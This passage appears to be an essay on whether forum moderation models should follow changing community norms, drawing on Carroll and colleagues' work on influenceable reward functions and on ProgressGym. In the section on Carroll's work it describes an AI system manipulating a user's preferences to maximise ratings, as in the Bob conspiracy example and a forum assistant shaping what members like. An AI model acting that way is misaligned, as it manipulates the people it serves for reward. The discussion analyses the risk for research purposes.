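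Gerard and Volkova note that departed members and silent readers contribute nothing to the acceptance signal. The owner could contact people who stopped posting in the past six months and ask them to judge the probe set alongside current members. The owner could also ask why they left, since some will have sold their tools and others may have been bullies whom the forum is better off without. Stricter filtering isn't a general solution, because Binns and colleagues point out that both heavy censorship and offensive comments drive people away.

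### Two changes with identical votes

Even honest and complete votes aren't enough to determine whether a model should follow a change in norms. For example, members of two woodworking forums might have accepted 20% of a certain kind of post five years ago and accept 60% now. On one forum, these posts are requests for help in imperfect English, and on the other, they are replies that mock people for their imperfect English. Most people would want a model to follow the first change and resist the second, but a model given only the dates and totals can't treat them differently.

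*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds the same difficulty in a formal model of a person whose preferences change, partly because of an AI system. The same numbers in the model can describe either objectionable or desirable influence, depending on the situation they are taken to represent. The model covers individuals, but the paper suggests it could extend to the changing norms of a group.

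In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A forum assistant trained for long-term engagement could have a similar incentive to make members like whatever it can easily supply. The risk is probably smaller when training on a fixed set of old votes, which involves less planning of this kind.

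Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences an AI system should serve.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
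| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of preferences alone | May permit little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences, treated as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
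| ParetoUD | Every version of the person's | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They base this on small invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

### Current members or earlier ones

A forum's current members have to live with its replies, which is a good reason to follow the norms they accept now. Many of the earlier voters have left, and a developer who overrules the current members needs some authority to do so. Members can also change their minds again if they regret a new custom. Following current norms works well on the first forum, where the model stops rejecting requests in imperfect English. On the second, it leads the model to approve of mockery, and as the people being mocked leave, the votes favor mockery even more heavily.

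The owner could follow only changes that the model didn't cause, as under the natural shifts objective. This would guard against the loop in which an assistant teaches members to like its own habits. But people can also become abusive without a model's influence, and the second forum's assistant would then still join in the abuse.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that merely following people's values tends to reinforce the status quo, including its moral blind spots. They suggest that AI systems should learn how morality has progressed and anticipate where it is going. They trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st to stand in for the people of the time. They then tested whether alignment methods could follow the changing values, predict later ones, or help the simulated people make moral progress.

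The results give little reason to prefer forecasting so far. With DPO, realigning the model to each century in turn scored 31.7 at matching future values, while two forecasting methods scored 31.3 and 30.1. When the AI system could also influence the simulated people, the more complex forecasting method did better, scoring 39.0 against 36.7 for realigning. The researchers call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent.

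A more basic problem is that the measure of progress gives more credit for resembling later centuries. *ProgressGym* describes its approach as neutral about the direction of moral change, but this measure assumes that later values are better. That assumption may be defensible over nine centuries that include the abolition of slavery, but it is much less convincing for five years on a web forum. A forecast that extended the rise from 20% to 60% would predict still more acceptance on both forums, and the spread of mockery would count as progress.

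The opposite approach is to hold a community to a norm it endorsed earlier. People sometimes bind themselves for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. A forum might likewise agree during a calm period that nobody may mock beginners, because members know how they behave in an argument. Newcomers might then join because of that promise. An assistant that kept to that rule would resist the second forum's slide into abuse.

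On the first forum, however, the same approach would keep rejecting people for their English. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not end such a lock-in, because people whose preferences the system has held in place may ask for more of the same. Serving people's early wishes can also make them miserable. In another of their examples, Derek wants to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he turns out to dislike.

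Which norms to follow depends largely on what the earlier members endorsed. Their votes against imperfect English were reactions, and perhaps no one ever defended them as a policy. If the founders had agreed to help anyone who wanted to learn, that principle would support welcoming the requests and banning the mockery, even if the founders didn't always live up to it. But whoever applies an old principle to new cases may read their own opinions into it.

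### Deliberated rules and outside limits

A vote records what someone liked but not why. When members deliberate about a rule, they have to give reasons, and the people it would affect can reply. The owner could randomly select thirty people from among regulars, quiet readers and people who recently left, give them real examples to discuss, and then put their proposed rule to all members.

This would probably suit the first forum, where someone could explain that he has built furniture for thirty years and is only new to English. On the second, those who enjoy mockery would have to defend it in front of its targets, which is harder than clicking an arrow. They might win anyway, especially if most of the targets have left. Deliberation also takes time and favours confident speakers, which is a drawback when the dispute is about people who write imperfect English. A deliberated rule can still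 become outdated, so it would be sensible for it to expire after perhaps two years.

Some protections shouldn't depend on a vote, and the law, the platform's policies or the developer's safety rules can set limits that no local majority can remove. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms and misinformation, and say that any correction has to come from outside the preference signal, for example by filtering the data or adding safety checks afterwards. They also advise against using the method across a whole platform, where it could entrench dominant norms and hide disagreement.

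A limit on personal abuse would stop the second forum's assistant from mocking anyone, even if every remaining member wanted it to. The law alone probably wouldn't, because making fun of someone's English is usually legal. Broader limits can also do harm. Binns and colleagues mention that moderation could harm a protected group by filtering African American Vernacular English. A filter with a similar fault could keep removing the first forum's requests for help long after its members had learned to welcome them.

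The right standard therefore seems to depend on whom a mistake would harm. Current acceptance among a representative sample is good enough for deciding how blunt an answer about wood grain may be, since members can easily reverse the change. The community should deliberate before adopting a change that burdens particular people. Limits imposed from outside the community should be narrow and cover only harms that no majority should be able to approve.

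In the meantime, a moderation model could apply the idea in ParetoUD by acting alone only where the earlier norm, current votes and the written rules all agree, and leaving everything else to people. It would remove spam by itself, but a moderator would decide about the imperfect English and the mockery. If 5% of posts were in dispute, a forum with 1,000 posts a week would have 50 to review, which a few volunteers could manage. A platform with a million posts a day would have 50,000 a day, and would have to choose which ones people review first.
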